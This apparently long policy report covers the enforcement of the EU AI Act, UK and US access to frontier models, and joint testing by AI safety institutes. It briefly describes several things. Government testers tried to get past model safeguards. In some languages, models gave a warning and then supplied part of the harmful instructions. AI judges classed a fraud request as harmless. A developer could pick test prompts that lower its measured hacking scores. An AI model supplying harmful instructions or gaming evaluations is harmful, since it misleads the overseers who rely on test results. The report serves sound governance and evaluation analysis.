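Data-protection authorities keep their existing powers over personal data. They can also be among the fundamental-rights bodies that may obtain documents about an AI system through the market surveillance authority. Governments have interpreted this category very differently. Euronews (2025) reported that Slovakia listed two such bodies, Bulgaria nine, Portugal 14 and Spain 22.

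### A complaint about a recruitment tool

Suppose a woman in Vienna applies for a job, and the employer's recruitment tool rejects her. A small Austrian software company sells the tool, which runs on an American developer's model. She suspects the tool marks down applicants who have taken parental leave.

She could complain to the AI Office through its online form, in any official EU language, if she gave her name and contact details. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the form covers systems under the office's own authority. This tool falls outside that authority because different companies made the tool and the model. The office could forward her complaint to a national market surveillance authority, but Austria had not named one as of November.

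An applicant in Riga would be better off, because Latvia has given the job to its Consumer Rights Protection Centre. But the centre could not yet penalise the software company for failing to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment among the fields where those requirements start in December 2027. The centre could already act if a chatbot had interviewed her without disclosing that it was AI, because the disclosure rule took effect in August 2026. In either city, she could also turn to the data-protection authority or an equality body under older laws.

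After December 2027, the Latvian centre could ask the software company how it had tested the tool for bias. The company might reply that the fault appeared after an update to the American model. The company could then use a separate channel to tell the AI Office that the developer had broken the rules on models, for example by withholding technical information it owed its customers. An engineer at the developer could report the same thing anonymously through a whistleblower form. The job applicant could use neither channel, and the complaint form available to her doesn't cover breaches of those rules.

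The centre might also need information about the model that the developer refused to provide. Article 75(3) of the Act lets the centre request it from the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. That could help establish the cause, but the developer may not have broken any rule, because a model can penalise career gaps even when its documentation is complete. In that case, the software company would still be responsible for selling a biased tool.

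If the American developer had made the tool itself, the Latvian centre would instead have to send the AI Office a reasoned request through Latvia's single contact point. The office could take up to four months to say whether it would act. The centre would still be responsible for the employer.

### How the authorities are supposed to work together

The Act provides several ways to connect the AI Office with national authorities, but few of them have had a public test.

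| Mechanism | Purpose | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European AI Board | Brings together one representative per country to advise and coordinate | National authorities meet under it |
| Single contact points | Give the public and other authorities one office to approach in each country | In place only in some countries |
| Mutual assistance | Lets authorities inspect and gather information for each other | No publicly known case |
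| Joint investigations | Let a national authority propose working on a case with the Commission | No publicly known case |
| Scientific panel | Advises the AI Office, and national authorities on request | Experts appointed; no publicly known advice on a case |

The board can only advise and coordinate. Marcelin contrasts the Act with European data-protection law, under which national authorities must follow a set procedure for cooperating on cross-border cases. In the recruitment example, the board could help Latvian and Austrian officials agree on what counts as a biased tool, but it could not make Austria appoint someone to look for biased tools.

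Contact points matter because most of the countries surveyed in Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026) plan to spread enforcement across several authorities. A country's device regulator, financial supervisor and telecoms regulator may therefore all need to agree before anyone answers a question from Brussels. National officials consider contact points important but see no quick solution, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* (2026).

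Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reported that the scientific panel has 60 independent experts. The panel could be especially useful to a small authority that has no one who can examine a model. Countries may have to pay the experts at the same rate as the Commission, which could discourage the authorities that need them most from using them.

Under the rules on mutual assistance, national authorities must help the AI Office with inspections and may investigate on its behalf. The office must tell them before it inspects a company in their country or orders a product off their market. But national authorities have little to gain from helping, because the AI Office publishes the decision and any fine goes into the EU's general budget. National police forces were slow to help Europol when Europol stood to get the credit. Market surveillance authorities could behave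 the same way, although the law obliges them to cooperate.

The law also restricts how the authorities can use one another's information. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X over sexualised images from Grok, under its rules for online platforms (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). If the AI Office later obtained useful evidence about Grok under the AI Act, the Commission could use it in the platform case only with the company's consent. This prevents documents that a company provides for one purpose from being used for another without its consent, but two teams within the Commission could each have to request the same document.

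### Late national authorities

EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities and contact points. A month later, only seven of the 27 were on the Commission's official list, according to ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025). Marcelin counted eight contact points on the list in March 2026.

The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* names eight member states: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain were still waiting for final adoption of their national decisions, although Spain had created a new agency for the purpose before the deadline.

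*Ευρώπη* (2026), an article published on 9 November in the Greek business publication Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, gives the latest count. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had no national authority, and ten other countries had made only provisional decisions. The Commission confirmed these figures. That leaves 11 of the 27 member states that had finished, 15 months after the deadline.

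These counts are not fully comparable. The eight in March included three provisional designations, so completed designations rose from five to 11. The Commission's list also counts contact points, and a country can have a working authority without being on it. Finland was missing from the list, although Cullen International reported in April that the country had an AI law and had given its telecoms regulator enforcement powers. Cullen also included Belgium among the countries that had chosen their telecoms regulators, which suggests that some of its entries were plans.

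An AI law does not guarantee that people have somewhere to complain. Denmark had one by April, according to Cullen, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August that the country had not appointed a national supervisor.

The Commission can start legal proceedings against a country that misses the deadline. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, wrote to the Commission asking it to do so, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported. Proceedings might make governments that had delayed act sooner, but they would not provide staff for a new authority.

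### Models first, high-risk products later

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, just three weeks after gaining its new powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that was a Saturday. Mätzler's firm represents model developers and had dealt with the office directly, so his date is more likely to be right.

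The AI Office sent requests about safety to some of the most advanced developers, and other requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. Each was titled "Simple request for information", though Mätzler thought the contents were less simple. A Commission official had told Soares (2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*) that the office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers, and the requests are consistent with this. They are an early step and give little indication of how the office would handle a developer that refused to cooperate.

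Starting with models makes some sense because one faulty model can affect thousands of products, and there are far fewer developers to question than companies selling AI tools. If the AI Office obtains proper documentation now, national authorities could use it when they begin checking high-risk systems 16 months later, in December 2027. Checks on products such as medical devices follow in August 2028. The delay also gives authorities time to hire people and standards bodies time to finish the technical standards companies will need.

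Authorities will know about dangers in a model well before they can apply the AI Act's requirements to the products that use it. Suppose the AI Office found in early 2027 that a frontier model consistently ranked women lower for technical jobs. It could raise the problem with the developer, but no national authority could yet penalise a recruitment company under the Act for failing to test its tool. Equality law would still apply, although an applicant would first have to suspect that the tool had treated her unfairly.

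A company that has sold at least one copy of a recruitment tool before December 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting the requirements until it makes a significant change. Companies therefore have a reason to release products before the deadline and to avoid improving them afterwards. The rules would need to specify whether a new version of the underlying model counts as a significant change. Makers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

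The order also leaves gaps in the enforcement of rules that already apply. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The AI Office can enforce this ban against a large platform. But if a small company builds an app on another developer's model, a national authority is responsible for enforcement, and six countries had no such authority a few weeks before the ban began.

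In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council of the EU postponed the high-risk requirements, citing late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The postponement was reasonable, since companies could hardly be expected to satisfy authorities that had not been set up. But it also gave governments that had missed their deadline less reason to set them up quickly.

### Staff or structure

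The AI Office has had trouble hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in September 2025 that it had more than 125 staff but still lacked a head for its safety unit. The office paid far less than AI companies, took months to process applications, and faced pressure to balance nationalities. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and by August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist.

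These problems make it harder for the office to evaluate models, but it still sent requests within three weeks. A few lawyers and specialists can write to a company, but testing whether its answers are true takes many more people, and the 36 whom Stan counted in the evaluation unit may soon have too much work. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase the enforcement staff to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The Omnibus includes a promise of "adequate resources" for the office, but the amount depends on the usual budget negotiations. The office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules, but this does not help it pay for investigations that find nothing wrong.

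National governments are short of money and experts too. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, said that most member states "are almost broke" and losing AI specialists to companies, according to PYMNTS's *EU Member States Face Funding Shortages to Enforce AI Act*.

Governments that failed to name any authority were probably held back less by a shortage of staff than by the difficulty of choosing a body and passing the law. A government can designate an existing regulator before hiring any engineers. Latvia, Lithuania and Cyprus did so early, although their governments are small, while Austria and Belgium, which are much richer, still had no authority in November. The early countries chose very different bodies, including a consumer agency, a cyber agency, a data-protection commission and a minister. When there is no obvious candidate, ministries have to negotiate, and each may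 want the new powers or want to avoid the cost of using them.

Nobody has published records of those negotiations, so it is impossible to say how much competition over authority mattered. Governments may also be slow at this kind of work. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, the EU had to extend the deadline for bids to build large AI data centres, partly to give countries more time. Those projects bring investment rather than inspections, so a dispute between regulators is unlikely to have caused that delay.

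Structure and staffing will probably matter at different stages. Naming an authority is mainly a political and legal decision, while using its powers takes money and people. A country could end its formal delay by giving the work to a telecoms regulator, but the regulator could then take two years to find someone who understands recruitment software.

### Moving more cases to the AI Office

The law firm A&O Shearman compared the EU institutions' positions during the negotiations and found broad agreement that one office should supervise both a model and its developer's own products. It noted that the Council, which represents national governments, wanted more exceptions. The final law kept several of them.

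The first argument for going further is that there are too few specialists in frontier models for each of 27 countries to hire a good team. The same tool may also be on sale in all of them, and a single office could investigate it once and reach one decision. That office could also examine the model and the product together, so the Latvian centre would not have had to request information. The applicant in Vienna would be better off with a distant authority than with none.

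The present boundary is also rather arbitrary. If the American developer bought the Austrian software company, the AI Office would become the supervisor of the company's recruitment tool, even though the tool and its faults had not changed. Moving all recruitment tools to the office would remove this inconsistency.

A specialist in language models may know little about Austrian employment practices and even less about kidney patients. Device regulators and financial supervisors already inspect the companies concerned and understand how people use the products. Moving their cases to Brussels would help coordinate work on the model but make all other work harder to coordinate. Employers would remain under national supervision unless the law changed that too.

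Workload is another objection. If each of the 27 countries sent the AI Office one request a month, the office would receive 324 a year. If each reply took the full four months, about 108 requests would be pending at any time, in addition to any investigations. An office with many cases and few staff would sensibly concentrate on the largest companies, so a complaint about a small recruitment firm might wait longer there than with the authorities in Riga.

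Concentrating cases in the Commission would also expose it to more political pressure. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Donald Trump threatened that the bloc would pay "a very big price", Soares reported. The Commission negotiates trade with the United States, so it may hesitate to penalise an American AI developer. A small country's regulator could be even easier to intimidate, but 27 regulators are less likely to all give way at once.

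The case for centralising is strongest where the model is the main source of risk, and weakest where most of the evidence is in a hospital, bank or workplace. A more limited change would let the AI Office handle complaints from countries that have no authority, until they appoint one. This would give the applicant in Vienna somewhere to complain without taking cases away from regulators that are already functioning. Some governments might be happy to leave the job to Brussels, so the arrangement would need an end date, and perhaps a requirement that those governments pay the costs.

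## Britain and the United States: institutes that test but cannot compel

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the autumn of 2026, have to ask developers for access to frontier models, whereas the European Union's AI Office can demand access and fine a developer that refuses. In September 2026 Anthropic released a powerful model that the British institute had not been able to test.

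### Access by consent

The institute had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the institute's job as building evidence about risks, informing the government and suggesting fixes to developers.

Testers can see a great deal when a company cooperates. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given government researchers internal security information and access to its systems at several stages of development, in versions it did not sell. The researchers tried to get past early safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, which describes this work, points out that a test after release can still find a fault, but too late to fix it before launch.

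A company is more likely to show an unfinished safeguard to an institute that cannot fine it, and it will expect the institute to be discreet. No AI statute sets out what the institute may pass to a sector regulator, so that depends partly on the terms on which the company shared the material. The institute can publish general results, and often does, but a regulator might need the exact method that defeats a safeguard. The company would want to keep that method private, and the institute has its own reasons not to circulate it.

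The institute may therefore have an incentive to tell regulators less than it knows. If it shared a developer's secrets with a body that could penalise the developer, the developer might give the institute less access to its next model. This is plausible, but there is no documented case of it.

### Claude Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners. The Financial Times reported that the company had given the model to American testing organisations but not to the UK institute, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

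The report is right on its main point, the lack of access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged it in a letter to a parliamentary committee, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations".

The reason is less certain. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic appears to have followed the request, but neither article dates the request, so the company may have decided before receiving it.

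An American official told Politico that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release at about the same time, but the official's account could still be true, because the American reviewers may have finished first. Bloomberg, however, described the request as a change of policy.

The White House then reversed its decision. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, an opinion article, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write that the institute regained access after 17 days. That is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's report of the reversal on 11 October. The gap in testing was longer, because Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before Politico's report, and no later agreement could provide a pre-release test.

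The reversal also leaves the institute without a right to test. It lets American developers share models early without defying the Trump administration, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, but they can still refuse. Narayan said he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest generation of models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

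A British law requiring access might not have helped in September. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, so a law covering models on the British market would not have applied to it. A broader law would have made Anthropic choose between obeying British law and following a request from its own government. Anthropic could have avoided that choice by keeping the model out of Britain for longer. Legal powers would be more useful against a developer that wanted to sell its model in Britain without giving British testers access.

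### How warnings about Mythos Preview reached the banks

The best-documented example of the institute's work reaching a regulator involves an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious weaknesses in widely used software.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | The institute's known part |
|---|---|---|
| By 12 April | The Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury hold urgent talks with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | None reported |
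| 13 April | Test results for Mythos Preview appear | Published them |
| 15 April | Ministers warn business leaders about AI cyber threats | Had published its results two days earlier |
| May | The Bank, the FCA and the Treasury tell firms how to prepare; an industry group meets | Attended the group's meeting |
| June | The industry group publishes guidance for firms | None reported; the NCSC helped |
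| 9 July | The Bank's governor writes to Parliament | He cites its test of another model |

The Financial Times reported the April talks, and CNA's *UK financial regulators rush to assess risks of Anthropic’s latest AI model* summarises its report, which Reuters could not immediately verify. The regulators were probably discussing Mythos Preview with the NCSC before the institute published anything. They may have seen the institute's results privately, but Anthropic's announcement was enough to alarm them.

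In independent testing, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated cyberattack. It also succeeded almost three-quarters of the time on tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. These results come from MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026), whose headline mistakenly calls the institute a regulator.

Ministers then gave the same warning to business leaders. In their open letter *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote that AI models could increasingly do work that had required rare expertise. The trade association techUK linked the letter to the institute's findings, including its estimate that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight (techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*).

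The fullest account of what the financial authorities did is *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (Bailey, 2026), written by the Bank's governor to the chair of the Treasury Committee. The Bank co-chairs the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, in which financial firms and authorities prepare for disruption. In May the group brought them together with the NCSC and the institute. Bailey wrote that the Bank was "fortunate" to be able to draw on the institute's expertise. He also cited the institute's April evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as evidence that Mythos Preview was no longer the only model of its kind.

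The Bank interpreted the test results. Bailey explained that success in a simulation does not show that a model could reliably attack a well-defended bank. He also worried about the software repairs that banks would have to make. By 22 May Anthropic claimed to have found 23,019 possible weaknesses in open-source software. Even if no criminal used them, banks and their suppliers would have to repair software much faster, and hurried repairs can cause outages. The institute could measure how well a model found weaknesses, but it took bank supervisors to work out how thousands of repairs would affect banks.

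The published response was mostly advice under existing rules. For example, the joint statement on the FCA website recommends that firms consider automated defences fast enough to match an AI-driven attack. That was a reasonable first step, since the Bank could hardly write new rules in a month. Supervisors may have been firmer in private, but Bailey said he could not publish information about individual firms.

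Hillier had also asked which part of government was in charge. Bailey replied that cyber resilience was "inherently a shared responsibility", and added in a footnote that the Treasury was the lead department for the sector. The same committee had criticised the lack of clear leadership when Northern Rock failed. In 2026 the authorities did agree on a joint statement within about a month, but they would have far less time in an attack on several banks at once.

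Oversight of suppliers moved more slowly. Under Britain's critical third parties regime, the Treasury can designate a company on which the financial system depends, and financial regulators then oversee the services it provides to that system. In April the Treasury Committee criticised the department for not committing to designate major AI and cloud companies before the end of the year, and Hillier said she remained perplexed by its "apparent inertia" (The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026)). By July, Bailey expected the first designations within days.

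This case shows that the institute can reach a regulator when a developer has already publicised the danger. If the institute instead discovered a danger in confidence, in a model nobody else had heard of, the Bank would depend on the institute, the NCSC or a minister deciding to tell it.

### The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

Britain already has a permanent body for cooperation between regulators, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The Competition and Markets Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office and the communications regulator Ofcom founded it in 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined in 2021. Legal powers remain with the individual members rather than the forum.

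Its members publish a joint work plan and have studied how to audit algorithms. In 2024 they began a pilot service for companies with questions about AI or digital products that concerned more than one regulator. A company could send one question and get one informal answer instead of approaching several regulators and comparing their replies. The service is useful before a product launch, when the regulators have time to draft an answer.

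The forum would have been much less useful in the cases described so far. Of the bodies in the hospital example, only the Information Commissioner's Office is a member, which leaves out the medicines regulator, the NCSC and the AI Security Institute. The Bank of England is not a member either, so the financial authorities used their own industry group to discuss Mythos Preview.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee examined the forum in 2021 and wanted a stronger version, with legal duties to cooperate. Its inquiry was independent of the forum's members. It assessed the forum's design but could not measure whether cooperation had improved the members' decisions, because the forum was only about a year old.

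Britain has at least 13 regulators with responsibilities for AI and none dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Adding the other nine to the forum would close some gaps, but a group of 13 regulators might not be well suited to deciding whether to switch off an AI system.

### A new regulator or a trusted institute

In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI law and a single regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (UK Parliament, 2026), which announced the call, describes the existing law as fragmented. That law applies mainly when someone uses an AI system, so it puts more responsibility on the user than on the designer. Regulators cannot test systems before release or block dangerous ones.

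The committee's report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), also lists the difficulty of identifying the cause of a harm as a problem with existing protections. The committee wants a regulator responsible for the whole supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026). In the hospital example, such a regulator could trace the wrong doses back to the developer's update.

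Another committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, reached a similar diagnosis out of concern for economic growth. *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in the rules on AI, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain models, the lack of mandatory incident reporting and the lack of a power to stop a dangerous system. The committee treats access to models and the power to stop them as separate gaps, so Parliament could give the institute a right to test and give another body the power to act on the results.

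Supporters of the present arrangement think Britain should protect what already works. In a House of Lords debate, a former minister opposed a single AI regulator and wanted existing regulators to apply common principles, balanced against their duties to support growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026)). The speaker also named the institute as something Britain was doing well. In his letter, De Zoete made a related point, crediting "trusted relationships" with getting the institute a range of important models.

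An example with invented numbers illustrates the two sides' disagreement. Suppose developers release ten models a year, each with one serious fault. They volunteer eight for testing and cooperate fully, so the institute finds 60% of the faults in those eight, or 4.8 on average. Under a law, the institute gets all ten models, but the developers' lawyers hand over only what the law requires, so it finds 45% of the faults, or 4.5 on average, slightly fewer than under the voluntary system.

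That result depends on the two missing models being no worse than the others. If each of those two has three serious faults, testers still find 4.8 faults under the voluntary system, but they find 45% of 14, or 6.3, under the law. The case for legal powers is therefore strongest if developers tend to withhold their most dangerous models. The events of September support this concern somewhat, because Mythos 5.1 was a highly capable model that only selected organisations could use, although the White House rather than the developer may have been responsible.

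Trust between officials and companies has other drawbacks. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, questioned a decision to let Matt Clifford remain chair of ARIA, a government research funding agency, while taking a senior role at Anthropic. In her letter, published by UK Parliament, she asked what assessment of conflicts of interest had preceded the decision. Her question was about ARIA, but an institute that relies on good relations with developers also has to show that it can judge them independently.

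Parliament has also had difficulty questioning the institute. The business committee asked in July for a meeting, but the institute did not confirm the request until September, when it proposed a date when members would be away. The committee's chair complained to de Zoete that this was no way for a public institution to work with Parliament (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The institute may simply have had a full diary, and making it statutory would not by itself have produced an earlier date.

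Legal powers would also do little for regulators that lack the staff to use them. Computer Weekly reported that regulators told the human rights committee in February that statutory powers alone could not deal with AI's ethical harms. A new regulator would compete with existing ones for the same few specialists.

The government has not settled the argument. Its deadline for answering the human rights committee passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Governments normally have two months to reply to a select committee, so an answer to the business committee is due in January 2027.

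### Testing and export controls in the United States

The American centre also relies on developers' consent. In 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It needs no agreement to test models whose weights anyone can download, and in 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

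The centre's early government partners were mainly security and research bodies. In November 2024 it set up a taskforce on AI and national security with the departments of defence, energy and homeland security, and the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. The founding members did not include the Food and Drug Administration, which would regulate the hospital's assistant, or the banking supervisors. The taskforce could examine whether a model would help someone make a weapon, but it did not connect the centre with the regulators of most everyday products.

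An executive order in June 2026 dealt with testing frontier models, and in September the White House reached a voluntary accord with AI companies. The centre still cannot compel a developer to hand over a model.

Even after the June order, members of Congress were unsure who was responsible for what. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), sent in August, senators asked which agencies and officials evaluated models and decided on their release, export and continued use. They named seven bodies, none of which regulated medicines or banks. The seven included the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the centre, along with its parent body, NIST, and NIST's parent, the Department of Commerce.

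The Department of Commerce can restrict a model without the developer's consent. On 12 June 2026 it used export-control law to require a licence for distributing a frontier model, according to the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026). The letter concerns Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the controls limited foreign access to both. Tarre (2026) reported in *Anthropic lifts export curbs as AI sovereignty fears grow* that the government had lifted the controls by 3 July.

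An export licence is a clumsy safety measure because it controls who receives a model but does not require the developer to fix it. If a model recommended dangerous drug doses, an export control might protect patients in Lyon but not in Ohio. Export controls are better suited to models that foreign attackers could misuse, though a criminal inside the United States could be just as dangerous.

In October Trump set up an AI task force. On 9 October it announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times. Reuters named no law that requires this, and the task force was itself assigned to examine whether laboratories should have a legal duty to report. Companies that want the administration's goodwill may comply anyway, but the demand is weaker than a duty a court could enforce.

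American financial authorities have mostly dealt with AI by questioning the firms they supervise. In April, before the British institute had published its results, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called major Wall Street banks to a meeting about Mythos Preview. In October, regulators in the United States and Europe were asking banks about AI agents, models built in China and plans for recovering from cyberattacks, six sources told Reuters (Constantin, 2026, *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks*). Few banks could say how a model behaves when its safeguards fail, though they can describe how they use it.

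### When a test finds a danger

Suppose each institute, testing an unreleased model, discovers that it can break into payment software used by many banks.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who would probably hear first | The developer, ministers and the NCSC | The developer, the Department of Commerce and security agencies |
| Must anyone tell the bank supervisors? | No AI statute requires it | No AI statute requires it |
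| Who could make banks protect themselves? | Financial regulators | Banking regulators |
| Who could restrict the model before release? | No regulator | The Department of Commerce, through export controls |

In Britain the institute would ask the developer to fix the model, and the NCSC could help the software's maker repair the weakness. Both would have good reason to tell few people at first, because a warning to every bank could reach a criminal before the repair was ready. But the Bank of England would know which payments had to keep running, and might need several days to arrange a substitute. Telling a few of its staff in confidence would give it that time without alerting the whole industry.

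The developer could still release the model whatever the institute had found. If it did, the financial regulators could only make banks strengthen their defences, and could deal directly with the software's maker only if the Treasury had designated it a critical supplier.

American officials would have stronger means of limiting the model's spread, and the centre is already part of the department that could use them. Bank supervisors might still find out late, because officials worried about foreign attackers would turn to the security agencies first.

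If the Department of Commerce restricted the model, the restriction could also stop the developer from showing it to the British institute. British banks may use the same payment software, and the Bank of England would then have to rely on American officials to warn it.

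## Joint testing by national safety institutes

If the Bank of England had to act on an American warning about payment software, it would need to know whether an American test measured the same thing as a British one. National safety institutes have worked on this problem since 2024 by testing models together. Their exercises show that competent teams can get quite different scores from the same model.

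### The network

The institutes cooperate through an international network that began in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. The other members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The network's first aims were to manage the risks of AI-generated content, test general-purpose models and assess the risks of advanced AI, according to the American National Standards Institute's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). The network has no powers over developers, and its members run the tests.

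In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change of focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The AI Security Institute says the new purpose is to strengthen the science behind evaluations. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. Another reason for the change may be that governments find it easier to agree on how to measure AI than on how dangerous it is, though this is conjecture.

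Members have published three joint exercises. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no later one.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading, questions in 14 languages | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking | Singapore and Britain; Australia and Japan repeated one language each |
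| July 2025 | Unnamed models, mostly working as agents | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking | Singapore, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office; France and South Korea ran variations |

### One model, three scores

The 2024 pilot gives the clearest comparison between institutes. The scores below come from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

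| Institute | Maths: correct answers | Reading: F1 score | Instructions for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 | Basic, with four worked examples |
| Britain | 94.8% | 73.3 | Basic, no examples |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 | Detailed, no examples, with step-by-step reasoning |

The teams had agreed on much of the maths test in advance. All three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. Singapore's first score was still 6.5 percentage points below the American one. The teams exchanged code and records of the model's answers, and found that their software differed in how it picked out the final answer and how much it let the model write. Correcting these differences cut Singapore's error rate from 10.1% to 3.8%, so the software had caused about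 six in ten of the apparent errors.

The testers had overlooked technical details that a short summary for a regulator would probably have left out. Conflicting professional norms are a poor explanation for the gap between their results, because the testers did similar work, met every week and wanted their results to agree.

The reading test included some questions that the passage did not answer, and the model had to identify these. The teams measured performance with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the model's answer is correct) and recall (how much of the correct answer it gives). They deliberately wrote different prompts. The American team spent extra time improving its instructions and scored 9.4 points higher than the British team.

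Both teams reported margins of error of less than half a point, far too small to cover the effect of choosing a different prompt. If a regulator had required a score of 80, the model would have passed the American test and failed the other two.

A developer could take advantage of this if a law accepted a test from any institute. It could choose a test with detailed instructions to measure useful skills, and one with basic instructions to measure hacking, where a low score looks safer.

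### Translation, scoring and agent software

In the later exercises, institutes avoided some of these differences by having one institute run most of a test. Singapore ran the language tests in February 2025, after members had translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and ways around a model's safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English. In some languages, including Cantonese and Kiswahili, models gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions.

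Another AI model marked the answers, and its marks looked fairly similar across languages. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that human reviewers found errors in these marks, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. This is good evidence for working together, because few institutes have staff who speak all ten languages. The human marks weren't perfect either. Vij and colleagues note that annotators sometimes changed their minds when they reread a prompt.

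Britain ran the hacking tests, and the members analysed the records with the same British software. They agreed on the prompts at the start, which saved them much of the checking that the pilot had needed.

Agents are harder to compare because they need software that gives them tools and returns the results. In July 2025, translators had to decide which parts of that software to translate along with the tasks. If they translated a person's name in a task but not in the tool that looked the person up, the tool could fail and make the agent seem less capable than it was.

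Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that one agent behaved safely in about 46% of the fraud and data-leak tasks on average, and the other in about 23%. But the two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal account, and the judges classed the request as harmless. People found some cases difficult too, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without making it anonymous.

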